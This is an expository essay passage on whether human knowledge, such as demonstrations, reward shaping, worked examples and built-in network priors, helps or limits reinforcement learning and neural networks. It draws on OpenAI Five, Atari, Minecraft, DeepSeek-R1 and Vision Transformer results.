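Dota 2 is a battle game between two teams of five, with hidden information and about 20,000 decisions per player in a typical match. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which learned the game by self-play without demonstrations. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0, and it then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public. Learning from human games is therefore unnecessary for top-level play even in a game this complicated, although the version OpenAI Five played included only 17 of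 the 117 characters.

OpenAI Five did use other kinds of human knowledge. At the start, its developers drew on their familiarity with the game to choose rewards for events such as collecting resources and killing opposing characters. They considered these rewards important for successful training. They also wrote scripts that decided the order in which characters bought items and learned abilities, which items they kept in reserve, and what the team's courier did. Berner and colleagues believed that the agent could eventually play better without these scripts, but it reached a superhuman level before they tried removing them.

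During ten months of training OpenAI Five, the developers changed the network, the training settings and the version of the game more than twenty times. Each time, they transferred the old weights into the new system, a process they called surgery. They then trained a new agent, Rerun, from random weights with the final settings. Rerun used about a fifth as much computation as the original training and won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. It was still improving when they stopped training it.

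This resembles the image networks that did worse after a warm start, but on a far larger scale. The original agent had levelled off below what a fresh one could reach. Some of the difference may come from settings, because Rerun had the best ones from the beginning, while the original agent trained through months of experiments. Rerun does not test the effect of human knowledge, because it started without the weights learned from the system's own earlier play but kept the same extra rewards and scripts. OpenAI Five has no matched full-scale run without those rewards and scripts, so their effect on its final performance is unknown.

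### Generals.io

Generals.io, a simpler strategy game, provides a better test of reward shaping. Two players expand across a grid of up to 23 × 23 squares and try to capture each other's general, whose position is hidden at first. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent from random weights with no human games and no reward except the final win or loss. After seven days of training on four GPUs, the agent was good enough to lead the public rankings in all ten weeks they covered. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

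An earlier agent reached the top 25 after imitating expert replays and receiving potential-based shaping, the kind of extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged. The new agent beat it 22 games to 1, losing only because of a connection failure. As with AlphaGo Zero's victories, the two agents differed in more than their use of human data. The new agent had a different network, and its simulator ran about 78 times as fast on the same hardware, so the human replays may have had nothing to do with the older agent's defeat.

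The effect of shaping is clearer, because Straka and colleagues ran the new system with and without it, four times each. The shaped agents led by an average of 150 Elo points after 24 hours and 90 after 48 hours, by which time the best unshaped agent had overtaken two of the four shaped ones. The final agent trained on roughly ten times as many frames as these runs did, and Straka and colleagues expect the gap to narrow further with more training. The same kind of knowledge had seemed essential for the earlier agent, which was trained with less computation. Without shaping, that agent became too aggressive and easy to exploit, and the shaped version won 71.9% of games against it.

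Shaping therefore sped up learning in Generals.io but seems to have affected final performance much less, as the theory of potential-based rewards predicts. The runs were too short to rule out a small permanent effect.

The final agent also had some human help. In a real match the generals start at least 17 steps apart, and an untrained agent almost never captures one by accident. Straka and colleagues began training with the generals two to six steps apart and increased the distance in five stages, moving on when the agent could reliably beat a random opponent. They designed this sequence to make the first reward easy to find. It didn't favour any particular strategy, and by the end the agent was playing the ordinary game.

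### Montezuma's Revenge and other Atari games

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb down two ladders and a rope, jump over a skull and climb another ladder before earning any reward. Random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps, so the game became a standard test of exploration.

Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, ran a nearly matched test of demonstrations on 42 Atari games. A person played each game between three and twelve times. Their agent, DQfD, learned first from recordings of this play and then from playing the games itself. It kept the recordings permanently in memory, and training continued to push its value estimates for the person's actions above those for other actions. The comparison agent had the same network design and main learning algorithm but no demonstrations.

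DQfD did better during the first million steps in 41 of the 42 games. On average, the other agent needed 83 million steps to catch up. Each agent's final result is its best average score over any period of 3 million steps in a run of 200 million:

| Game | Best human demonstration | DQfD | Without demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 34,900 | 4,638 | 0.1 |
| Private Eye | 74,456 | 42,457 | 154 |
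| Hero | 99,320 | 105,929 | 22,290 |
| Road Runner | 20,200 | 50,200 | 51,688 |
| Gopher | 22,520 | 7,810 | 12,003 |
| Video Pinball | 32,420 | 19,123 | 101,340 |

Across the 42 games, the agent without demonstrations scored higher in 22 and DQfD in 20, often by small margins. Demonstrations raised scores greatly in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where rewards are rare. The near-even split fits the conditional view and is hard to reconcile with the idea that human examples usually lower or usually raise scores.

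In Road Runner, agents can get very high scores with a trick quite unlike human play. DQfD scored far higher than any of its demonstrations and almost as high as the other agent, so the human examples did not prevent it from finding a better way to play.

Video Pinball is the game where human demonstrations are most likely to have lowered final performance. DQfD scored less than a fifth as much as the agent without demonstrations, and less than the person's best game. DQfD is trained throughout to favour the person's actions, which could explain the low score. However, it also had an extra penalty on large weights, which could have slowed its learning. Each agent was run only four times, and scores may not have levelled off after 200 million steps.

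A demonstration can also help an agent that isn't trained to imitate it. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) recorded one game that scored 71,500 points, using a tool that let them go back and correct mistakes. They rewarded their agent only for points, not for copying the recording, and started it near the recording's end, where the next reward was close. Once at least 20% of its attempts matched the recorded score from there, they moved the starting point slightly earlier, and they repeated this until the agent was playing from the beginning.

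The agent scored 74,500. It picked up more diamonds than the demonstrators had, and it used a key that they had not known would reappear after a while. But it still followed most of their route, and what it had learned was fragile. When Salimans and Chen made the game repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, its average score fell to 10,000.

Go-Explore replaced the human recording with ones the program found for itself. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, describe how it works:

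1. The program keeps an archive of the situations it has reached and the best route to each. It groups similar situations together by shrinking the screen image.
2. It picks a promising situation and returns there by restoring the game to that saved state.
3. It explores from there with random actions and adds anything new to the archive.
4. When exploration is finished, a network learns from the best routes by a modified version of Salimans and Chen's method, with random disturbances added so that the result is less fragile.

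Without any knowledge specific to the game, Go-Explore scored 43,791 in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. It was tested under the same kind of disturbance that had reduced the score of Salimans and Chen's agent to 10,000. Demonstrations are therefore unnecessary even in a game known for rare rewards, if the system explores well. However, Go-Explore relied on restoring saved states of the game, and a robot cannot restore a real kitchen to an earlier state.

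Features chosen by humans then raised the score much further. Ecoffet and colleagues told the program to group situations by the explorer's position, room and level and the keys it held. The average score rose to 1,731,645, about 40 times the earlier score and above the human record of 1.2 million. In another game, Pitfall, similar features raised the score from 6,954 to 102,571, out of a possible 112,000. The features could help this much because they described what mattered in the game, which made exploration more efficient, and left the program to choose its own moves and find the best route.

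An earlier version, described in *Go-Explore* (2019), also used hand-chosen features and scored over nine times as high as published results from systems that imitated human demonstrations. The paper attributes this to the higher quality of the routes the program found. Poor demonstrations can evidently limit a system that imitates them, but this comparison only replaced human demonstrations with another kind of human knowledge, the hand-chosen features.

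DeepMind's Agent57 used neither demonstrations nor features of this kind. In *Agent57* (2020), Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues gave it an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. It learned 32 policies, some geared mainly to exploration and others mainly to scoring points, and a separate controller selected among them during training. Agent57 was the first deep RL agent to beat the standard human benchmark in all 57 games of the Atari test set. It beat the benchmark in the first 51 games within 5 billion frames. Montezuma's Revenge took longer, and the last game, Skiing, took 78 billion frames. Its successor, MEME, needed far less training, as the title of *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) indicates.

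In Montezuma's Revenge, then, human demonstrations mainly saved time. DQfD came close to the average human score within 200 million steps, while the matched agent without demonstrations scored almost nothing. Agent57 and Go-Explore, which explored better and trained for much longer, later reached higher scores without human examples. Their scores are not directly comparable because Agent57 was tested with little or no disturbance, which made its tests easier than Go-Explore's. No one has trained either system to the end both with and without demonstrations, so we don't know whether human examples would still change the result for a system that explores well.

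### Minecraft

Minecraft has no score to maximise, so researchers often set agents the goal of finding diamonds. A player has to gather wood, make a series of better tools, and then dig deep underground in a world that is different every time.

OpenAI's VPT, described in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022), learned from videos of people playing. Such videos do not record which keys the players pressed, so the researchers first paid people to play while a program recorded their actions. They used 1,962 hours of this play to train a network to infer each action from the images before and after it. The network identified 90.6% of key presses correctly. The researchers then used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video with actions, and trained a second network to imitate them.

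Imitation alone produced a weak player. It made an average of 0.19 crafting tables an hour, an early step toward better tools, while the paid players made 5.44. After RL, it could make diamond tools, which takes a skilled person more than 20 minutes and about 24,000 actions. Baker and colleagues also tried RL from scratch and found that learning even to collect wood was nearly impossible. Breaking one log takes 60 attack actions in a row. If random play attacks half the time, the chance of 60 in a row is 1 in 2^60, the same as in the earlier task with 60 choices.

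DreamerV3 then became the first algorithm to find diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human data, according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). Every copy trained on the game succeeded within 100 million steps. DreamerV3 learns a world model and practises inside it, so it learns more from each step of real play. Several other algorithms got as far as an iron pickaxe with the same amount of play, but none found a diamond.

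This result is compatible with VPT's because the two agents faced different tasks. VPT used an ordinary mouse and keyboard, crafted items by moving them on screen, and went on to make tools from its diamonds. DreamerV3 had simplified controls that crafted an item in a single action, and blocks broke faster than in the normal game. These changes removed much of the difficulty that made RL from scratch fail in VPT's setting. They are also a form of human knowledge, since people decided which actions were worth combining.

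VPT also used far more data. Its 70,000 hours of video, at 20 frames a second, contain about 5 billion frames, 50 times the number of steps DreamerV3 took. A better learning method and easier controls together made up for the missing human data, but the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

Dreamer 4 returned to mouse and keyboard controls and learned entirely from recordings. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained a world model to predict what the player would see after each action. They then trained a policy to imitate the recorded players and improved it with RL inside the model. During RL, a penalty kept the policy fairly close to a frozen copy of the one learned by imitation. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds from recordings alone, a task that takes more than 20,000 actions. It also did substantially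 better than the version of VPT that learned only from recordings, while using a hundredth of the data.

Hafner and colleagues used RL to go beyond the strategies in the recordings, but the agent can practise only what its model predicts correctly. If no recorded player tried a technique, the model may have no good basis for predicting its results. More RL inside the same model would not correct this, but an agent playing the real game could try the technique and see its results.

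Training on human play let agents get diamonds in Minecraft using a mouse and keyboard, so in practice it improved the final result as well as the speed of learning. VPT's attempt at reinforcement learning from scratch is the closest to a matched comparison, but it failed so early that we can't tell how well an agent without human data would eventually play. A more informative experiment would give DreamerV3's learning method the full mouse and keyboard controls and train it with and without human video until neither version improved.

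## Language models: worked examples against reward alone

DeepSeek's language models allow a closer comparison than the Minecraft agents do. In January 2025 the company released two models built from the same base model. R1-Zero learned to solve problems through reinforcement learning (RL) alone. R1 first went through a short stage of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked solutions, called a cold start, and then RL. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) write in *DeepSeek-R1* that they left SFT out of R1-Zero because they suspected that human reasoning would restrict its exploration.

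### How R1-Zero trained

R1-Zero's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares a model's answers to the same question with one another. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A program checked every answer by comparing the final result with a known one or by running code on a set of tests. The model received rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer between the required markers, but the content of the reasoning was not graded.

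GRPO then calculates an advantage for each answer i from its reward rᵢ:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one, but limits how much each update can change. Ignoring the format reward, suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 3.87, so rare successes have a strong effect. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

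GRPO also penalises the model for moving away from a reference policy. DeepSeek replaced this reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed change but did not permanently keep R1-Zero close to the base model.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. Like o3, it learned to check its work even though training rewarded only the results.

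### The human knowledge in R1-Zero

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which its name recalls, R1-Zero did not learn from scratch. Its base model had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which DeepSeek took from web pages and e-books. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this text contained a lot of mathematics and code, so the model had already seen many examples of reasoning. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero skipped only the last and smallest stage of learning by imitation. In this respect it is closer to AlphaGo Master, which started from human games, than to AlphaGo Zero.

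How much RL helped depended heavily on the base model. DeepSeek first tried the method on two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their answers grew longer, they tended to repeat themselves. Models with 32 billion weights or more did improve. Size was not the only factor, though, because RL later worked on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics. After RL, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version its own developers trained to follow instructions. A base model that knows more mathematics probably solves more problems by luck at the start, which gives RL more correct answers to reinforce.

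R1-Zero also needed tens of thousands of problems with known answers or tests, many of them from human examinations and programming contests. Absolute Zero, a 2025 method from other researchers, trains without human-written problems. It still starts from a language model trained on human text, so it keeps the largest source of human knowledge.

### Finding the fair comparison

DeepSeek published scores for R1-Zero, R1 and three intermediate versions of R1. CNMO is a Chinese high-school mathematics olympiad, GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains recent programming contest problems. The Codeforces column gives ratings, and the others give percentages.

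| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL on the base model | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 50.0 | 1444 |
| Dev1 | Cold start on the base model | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 57.5 | 1534 |
| Dev2 | Dev1, then RL on reasoning problems | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 63.5 | 1687 |
| Dev3 | SFT on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 1746 |
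| R1 | Dev3, then RL on reasoning and general tasks | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2029 |

Dev1 had not yet had any RL, so its low mathematics scores should be compared with those of the base model, which scored 15.6% on AIME when R1-Zero's training began. Imitating a few thousand solutions raised that to 59.0%, so Dev1's low scores don't show that the cold start did serious damage.

R1-Zero and Dev2 both went through RL on reasoning problems, but only Dev2 had a cold start, so the two can be compared to see whether the cold start lowered the result of RL. Dev2 did worse in mathematics and science, by 3.9 points on AIME 2024, 14.2 on CNMO and 5.1 on GPQA Diamond. It did better at programming, by 13.5 points on LiveCodeBench and 243 rating points on Codeforces. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gap there amounts to about one problem, but the gap on CNMO is harder to dismiss.

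Three other differences favoured R1-Zero. It could write up to 65,536 tokens per answer for its last 2,200 steps, while Dev2 trained with a limit of 32,768. R1-Zero's scores jumped when DeepSeek raised its limit. Dev2 also received a reward for keeping its reasoning in one language, which slightly lowered programming scores in a separate test. R1-Zero used 101,000 GPU-hours, while all of R1's training stages together used 41,000. Any of these differences could explain why Dev2 was weaker in mathematics, but they cannot explain why it was stronger in programming. Part of that lead may come from following instructions about format, since Dev2 scored 72.0% on a test of following instructions exactly and R1-Zero scored 46.6%.

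The later stages are weaker evidence about the cold start, because DeepSeek went back to the base model's original weights to train Dev3. About 600,000 of Dev3's examples were reasoning problems with correct solutions, mostly found by Dev2, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and translation. Dev3 then beat Dev2 in every column of the table. Discarding the weights and keeping the experience had also helped the Atari agents that overfitted their early play. Here, however, DeepSeek also threw out the wrong solutions, which may be enough to explain the improvement.

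The finished R1 scored 9.3 points below R1-Zero on CNMO and 4.3 points below it on GPQA Diamond. These gaps are the most likely signs of permanent harm from worked examples, if they did any. But R1's last stage of RL lasted only 1,700 steps, and in the final 400 DeepSeek also rewarded answers that people would prefer. DeepSeek did not train R1 for as long as R1-Zero, so we don't know whether longer training would have closed the gaps.

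### Where the worked examples came from

R1's cold start contained much less human reasoning than one might expect. DeepSeek produced most of the examples as follows:

1. It collected thousands of varied problems, and R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each.
2. It kept the solutions that had the right answer and a readable format.
3. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational style.
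4. A language model rewrote more solutions in the same style, and people checked the results.

Guo and colleagues do not say what percentage of the examples began with R1-Zero, but R1-Zero appears to have supplied nearly all the difficult reasoning. Another DeepSeek model wrote short solutions to very easy sums. The rewriting was mainly meant to make the product more pleasant to use, since people find reasoning easier to follow when it stays in one language and sounds like a person thinking.

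The cold start therefore passed on R1-Zero's own discoveries in a more human style, and R1 benefited indirectly from R1-Zero's 101,000 GPU-hours. Guo and colleagues say their study demonstrates that SFT can impede exploration, because human solutions often leave out steps such as reflection and checking. Their explanation is plausible, but comparing the two models does not test it. A proper test would add a third model, trained first on solutions people had worked out for themselves and then with the same RL.

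DeepSeek's experiments with smaller models show that worked examples can be far better than reward alone when they come from a stronger system. After more than 10,000 steps of RL, Qwen2.5-32B scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. Another copy, trained to imitate R1's 800,000 examples with no RL, scored 72.6%, and it also scored higher on every other test DeepSeek reported. R1 is a much larger model that was itself trained with RL, so these results don't show that RL is unnecessary.

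### Too much imitation before RL

DeepSeek's cold start used only two or three passes through the examples. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of much longer imitation. They trained EvoLM-4B, a small language model, on worked mathematics solutions for either 2 or 32 passes, then gave both versions the same RL training.

| Passes through the solutions | Entropy before RL | Average score before RL | Average score after RL | Gain |
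|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.184 | 9.1 | 17.0 | 7.9 |
| 32 | 0.024 | 10.0 | 14.9 | 4.9 |

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A value of 0.024 means the model is almost certain of nearly every token it writes, so its 8 or 16 attempts at a problem tend to be alike and GRPO has little to compare. The longer imitation training gave the model a slightly better score before RL but a clearly worse one afterwards. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in the simulated ant.

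The overtrained model's weights also moved less during RL, even though training produced stronger signals for changing them. Liu and colleagues undid much of the damage by averaging the overtrained weights equally with those of the base model, then resetting the small set of units most responsible for the overconfident predictions. The repaired model scored only 5.4 before RL but 17.5 after it. The repair also raised the final score of the model that had made just two passes from 17.0 to 17.6, although its mathematics scores fell slightly and the whole gain came on other subjects.

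The effect was less consistent in a test where a larger model, Qwen3-8B, dealt with simulated customers. After RL, the overtrained version completed fewer retail tasks than the moderately trained one (70.3% against 78.3%) but more airline tasks (19.9% against 16.1%). Liu and colleagues chose 32 passes, an extreme amount of imitation, to make the problem easy to see.

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues studied more ordinary amounts of SFT in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025). They trained hundreds of models, using more than a million GPU-hours, and tested each on seven sets of mathematics problems. For Llama3-8B, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RL.

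The same examples had different effects on different models. With Mistral-NeMo-12B, adding more examples improved the scores before and after RL. Repeating the examples kept raising the score before RL for up to four passes, but the final score stopped rising after two. With Qwen3-4B, more examples greatly improved the score before RL but left the final score about the same, and repeating them lowered the final score. In some cases a model did substantially better with RL alone than with SFT first. Perhaps Qwen3 had already learned most of what the examples could teach, so further imitation only narrowed its behaviour.

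The choice of examples had a similar effect. Short solutions were easy to imitate and quickly raised the score after SFT, but models trained only on short solutions often did worse after RL than those trained on a mixture of lengths. If a company gives SFT and RL to separate teams with separate targets, the SFT team could easily choose the short solutions and meet its own target while making the final model worse.

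Kang and colleagues found that a model's score after RL is easier to predict from its pass@64 before RL, the share of problems it solves at least once in 64 attempts, than from its ordinary score, pass@1. Among Mistral models trained on different examples, pass@64 had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the score after RL, where 1 means identical rankings. Pass@1 had a correlation of 0.70. RL can reinforce a solution only if the model sometimes finds it, so a model that occasionally solves many problems has more room to improve than one that reliably solves fewer.

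These results make it doubtful that the harm comes from something specific to human reasoning. Kang and colleagues used solutions written by other AI models, including R1. Imitation that lasts too long, or covers too narrow a range of solutions, can lower final performance whoever wrote the examples.

### Examples that teach only the format

Even if too much imitation does harm, doing without it entirely, as R1-Zero did, can be a bad choice for a small model. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) trained OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems with human-written solutions. They counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right.

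| Examples before RL | Score after RL |
|---|---|
| None | 35.00% |
| Thousands of correct human solutions | 60.71% |
| 8 short solutions with wrong arithmetic | 69.30% |

Each of the eight wrong solutions had a question, one line of reasoning and an answer, laid out in the required format. One gave the sum of 655 and 115 as 26. The solutions taught the model where to put its reasoning and final answer, though they could not have taught it any mathematics. The scoring program accepted answers only in that exact format, so without these examples the model would often have earned no reward even when its arithmetic was right.

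Misra and colleagues also damaged the human solutions by introducing six kinds of mistake that the model had made in an earlier run, such as using the wrong number or forgetting a step. They carried each mistake through to the end of the solution. They varied the kind and position of the mistake, the share of damaged solutions, and whether the final answer was also wrong, which gave 361 versions of the examples. When every solution was damaged, the average score after SFT fell to 13.80%, from 43.61% with correct solutions. But RL raised the average to about 60% regardless of how many solutions were damaged. Even the worst version ended only 1.83 points below the one with correct solutions.

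The model in this experiment kept almost none of the errors in its examples, though developers often fear that models will. This was because RL used the correct answers to all the training problems and could expose each mistake. The result fits Sutton's view that prior knowledge must be tested against some truth.

The gap between 60.71% and 69.30% is also some of the best evidence that human worked examples can lower final performance. The human solutions were correct and relevant, the RL was the same, and training went on until scores stopped rising. Yet the model trained on those solutions ended up worse than one that had started from eight nonsense examples. Misra and colleagues suggest that detailed solutions tied the model to particular methods. But the human solutions also involved hundreds of times as much SFT, and the studies by Liu and Kang show that the amount of SFT alone can do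 harm. A run with only eight of the human solutions would help separate the two explanations.

Another reason for caution about that gap is that eight short solutions with correct arithmetic led to a score of 60.93%, more than 8 points below the result with wrong arithmetic. Wrong arithmetic is unlikely to make examples more useful, so some of these differences are probably due to chance. But almost all the other sets of short solutions beat the human ones, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole advantage. The main weakness of the model that went straight to RL, with no examples, was that it solved problems unreliably. Its disadvantage shrank when it had more attempts, and with 32 attempts per problem it solved 80.1%, less than 10 points behind the others.

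### Does RL add abilities?

If RL only makes a model better at producing solutions it could already find, the text it learned from limits what reward can achieve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem.

An example shows why the number of attempts matters. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After RL, it solves A in 90% and never solves B. Its pass@1, averaged over the two problems, rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve A and would have a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.98²⁵⁶) of solving B, so RL reduces the average pass@256 from almost 100% to 50%.

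Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. Models trained by RL did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics and science problems, a base model with 32 billion weights led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

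Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success, because a mathematics answer can be right even if the reasoning is wrong. So the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems the models solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model to 23 of 25. Guessing is even less likely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

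They also tried several ways of preventing the decline. Six RL algorithms gave similar results. Taking 32 answers per question during training instead of 8 helped slightly, as did making the trained model's choices more random, but the base model still did better. A penalty for leaving the reference policy gave a much lower pass@128, even though it might be expected to preserve variety. A similar penalty had helped AlphaStar a great deal. Only imitation clearly extended the range of problems a model could solve. A model with 7 billion weights trained on R1's solutions scored well above its base model at every number of attempts.

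*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) concluded, more hopefully, that prolonged RL does expand what language models can solve. Yue and colleagues had left this possibility open. Their results apply to the RL methods and amounts of training then in use, and they hoped that longer training, better exploration and tasks with many rounds of interaction would do more.

Both sides could be right, because a very small chance of success is hard to tell apart from none. Imagine a problem that takes ten steps, and a base model that gets each step right one time in ten. It would solve the problem once in ten billion attempts, so no realistic test would count the problem as solvable. If RL on easier problems taught the model to get each step right nine times in ten, it would solve the whole problem in about 35% of attempts. The base model could already get each step right some of the time, but the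 ability to solve the whole problem would in practice be new. Pass@256 would show such a gain. The models that Yue and colleagues tested mostly showed the reverse, so their training evidently produced few gains of this kind.

### A few examples at the limit of ability

GRPO has an obvious weakness here. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, about 98% of its groups of 16 answers will contain no success, and the model will learn nothing from them. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used worked examples to deal with these problems in particular. Their method has three stages:

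1. The model makes up to 256 attempts at each training problem, which shows how hard the problem is for that model.
2. The researchers choose 10 problems that the model solves only after more than 32 attempts, and 10 that lie just beyond its reach. A teacher supplies worked solutions to these 20 problems, and the model learns to imitate them.
3. The model goes through ordinary GRPO on problems that are difficult for it but still produce some successes.

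They repeated this three times, measuring the model's ability again each time. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the final pass@256 averaged 9.8 percentage points higher than that of the base models. Ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. This result is consistent with Yue and colleagues' claim that ordinary RL adds little at this number of attempts, though it is much closer to no change than to a serious decline.

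The new method added the teacher's solutions but also changed the choice of practice problems, so the solutions may not account for all of the improvement. But better selection alone would not produce a first success on a problem the model cannot solve. Training on twenty worked examples at a time, unlike making 32 passes through a large collection, also leaves most of the model's behaviour unchanged. RL can then select the useful parts of the teacher's approach.

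## Structure built into neural networks

RL can change what a model learned from worked examples, but it cannot remove an assumption that developers built into the network. On the conditional view, such an inductive bias should do lasting harm if it is wrong and the network has enough data and computation to learn something better. Researchers have tested this by comparing specialised and general networks on photographs, colliding objects, molecules and proteins.

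### Assumptions about position and rotation

A convolutional network detects a pattern, such as a vertical edge, by sliding one small grid of weights, called a filter, across the whole picture. A grey picture of 224 × 224 has 50,176 pixels, so a layer that connected every pixel to every point of an output of the same size would need about 2.5 billion weights, while a 3 × 3 filter needs nine. Using so few weights assumes that nearby pixels are the most relevant to each other and that a pattern worth detecting in one part of the picture is worth detecting everywhere else.

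A network is equivariant if changing its input in a certain way changes its output in the matching way. In symbols,

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

For a molecule, x could be the positions of the atoms, g a rotation and f the network's prediction of the force on each atom. If the molecule is turned by 90 degrees, the true forces turn by 90 degrees too, and developers can design a network whose predictions always do the same. The molecule's energy is a single number, so the rotation should not change it. Convolution is equivariant to shifts, so when a cat in an image moves ten pixels to the right, the filter's response moves with it.

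Developers can teach a symmetry without building it in, by training an ordinary network on rotated or shifted copies of each example. The network must use some of its training to learn the symmetry, and usually learns it only approximately. AlphaGo Zero's developers used this method for the symmetries of the Go board.

### A prior that wins early and loses late

In many tasks, a network's error falls roughly as a power of C, the computation used in training. Suppose the error is 2C^(−0.10) with a prior and 4C^(−0.15) without it. The prior gives a better start, but the error falls more slowly. The two are equal when

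2C^(−0.10) = 4C^(−0.15), so C^(0.05) = 2 and C = 2²⁰

or about a million units of computation.

| Computation | Error with the prior | Error without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁰ | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 2²⁰ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2³⁰ | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 2⁴⁰ | 0.13 | 0.06 |

At a budget of 2¹⁰, removing the prior raises the error by 41%, so a researcher who stopped there might reasonably keep the prior. At 2⁴⁰, however, the prior doubles the error. A comparison at one budget therefore can't show which network will be better at a much larger one. To predict that, researchers need to know how steeply each network's error curve falls.

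The error curves of networks with and without a correct prior need not cross. If the error after computation C were 2C^(−0.15) with the prior and 4C^(−0.15) without it, the prior would halve the error at every budget, and the network without it would need about 100 times as much computation to reach the same error. If the prior also made the curve steeper, its advantage would grow with computation. Training can be seen as narrowing down a set of possible functions, and a network with a correct symmetry built in starts from a smaller set that still contains the right one.

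A wrong prior can also cause errors that more data cannot remove. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network in which each atom receives information only from its nearest neighbours. Such a network cannot learn effects that depend on atoms further away, however much data it is trained on.

A network with a correct prior can still perform worse than a more general one if the prior makes each training step slower. Modern chips are fastest at large, regular matrix multiplications, but specialised networks often use many small operations instead. They may therefore complete much less training in the same time on the same hardware.

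### Convolution and the Vision Transformer

The best-known evidence for a crossing comes from image recognition. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied a transformer, the network design behind most language models, to pictures with as few changes as possible. Their Vision Transformer cuts a picture into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, so a picture of 224 × 224 pixels becomes 196 patches, and it treats the patches like the words of a sentence. From the first layer on, information can pass between any two patches, however far apart they are.

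The network receives a learned code for each patch's place in the sequence, but at the start these codes contain nothing about which patches are neighbours. After training, nearby patches had similar codes, as did patches in the same row or column of the picture. Codes that described the two-dimensional layout from the start brought no significant gain, presumably because the network could learn the layout without them.

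When trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs, the transformers scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size, but more data reversed the order. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained both kinds of network on parts of a collection of 303 million images. One small transformer was much worse than a convolutional network that used similar computation when both were trained on 9 million images, but better with 90 million or more. The largest transformer reached 88.55% on ImageNet, against 87.54% for a large convolutional network that had used about four times as much computation. They concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

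In the same paper, the researchers also tested hybrids, with convolution in the early layers and a transformer on top. These did slightly better than pure transformers at small compute budgets and about equally well at large ones. This points to a milder conclusion, that within the range tested, adding convolution to a transformer stopped helping as compute grew but did not start to hurt.

The convolutional networks in the original comparison also used an older design. According to *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), later work found that such networks reach similar accuracy when trained with modern methods. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) introduced ConvNeXt, an updated convolutional network that matched or outperformed transformers of similar size after training on a large dataset.

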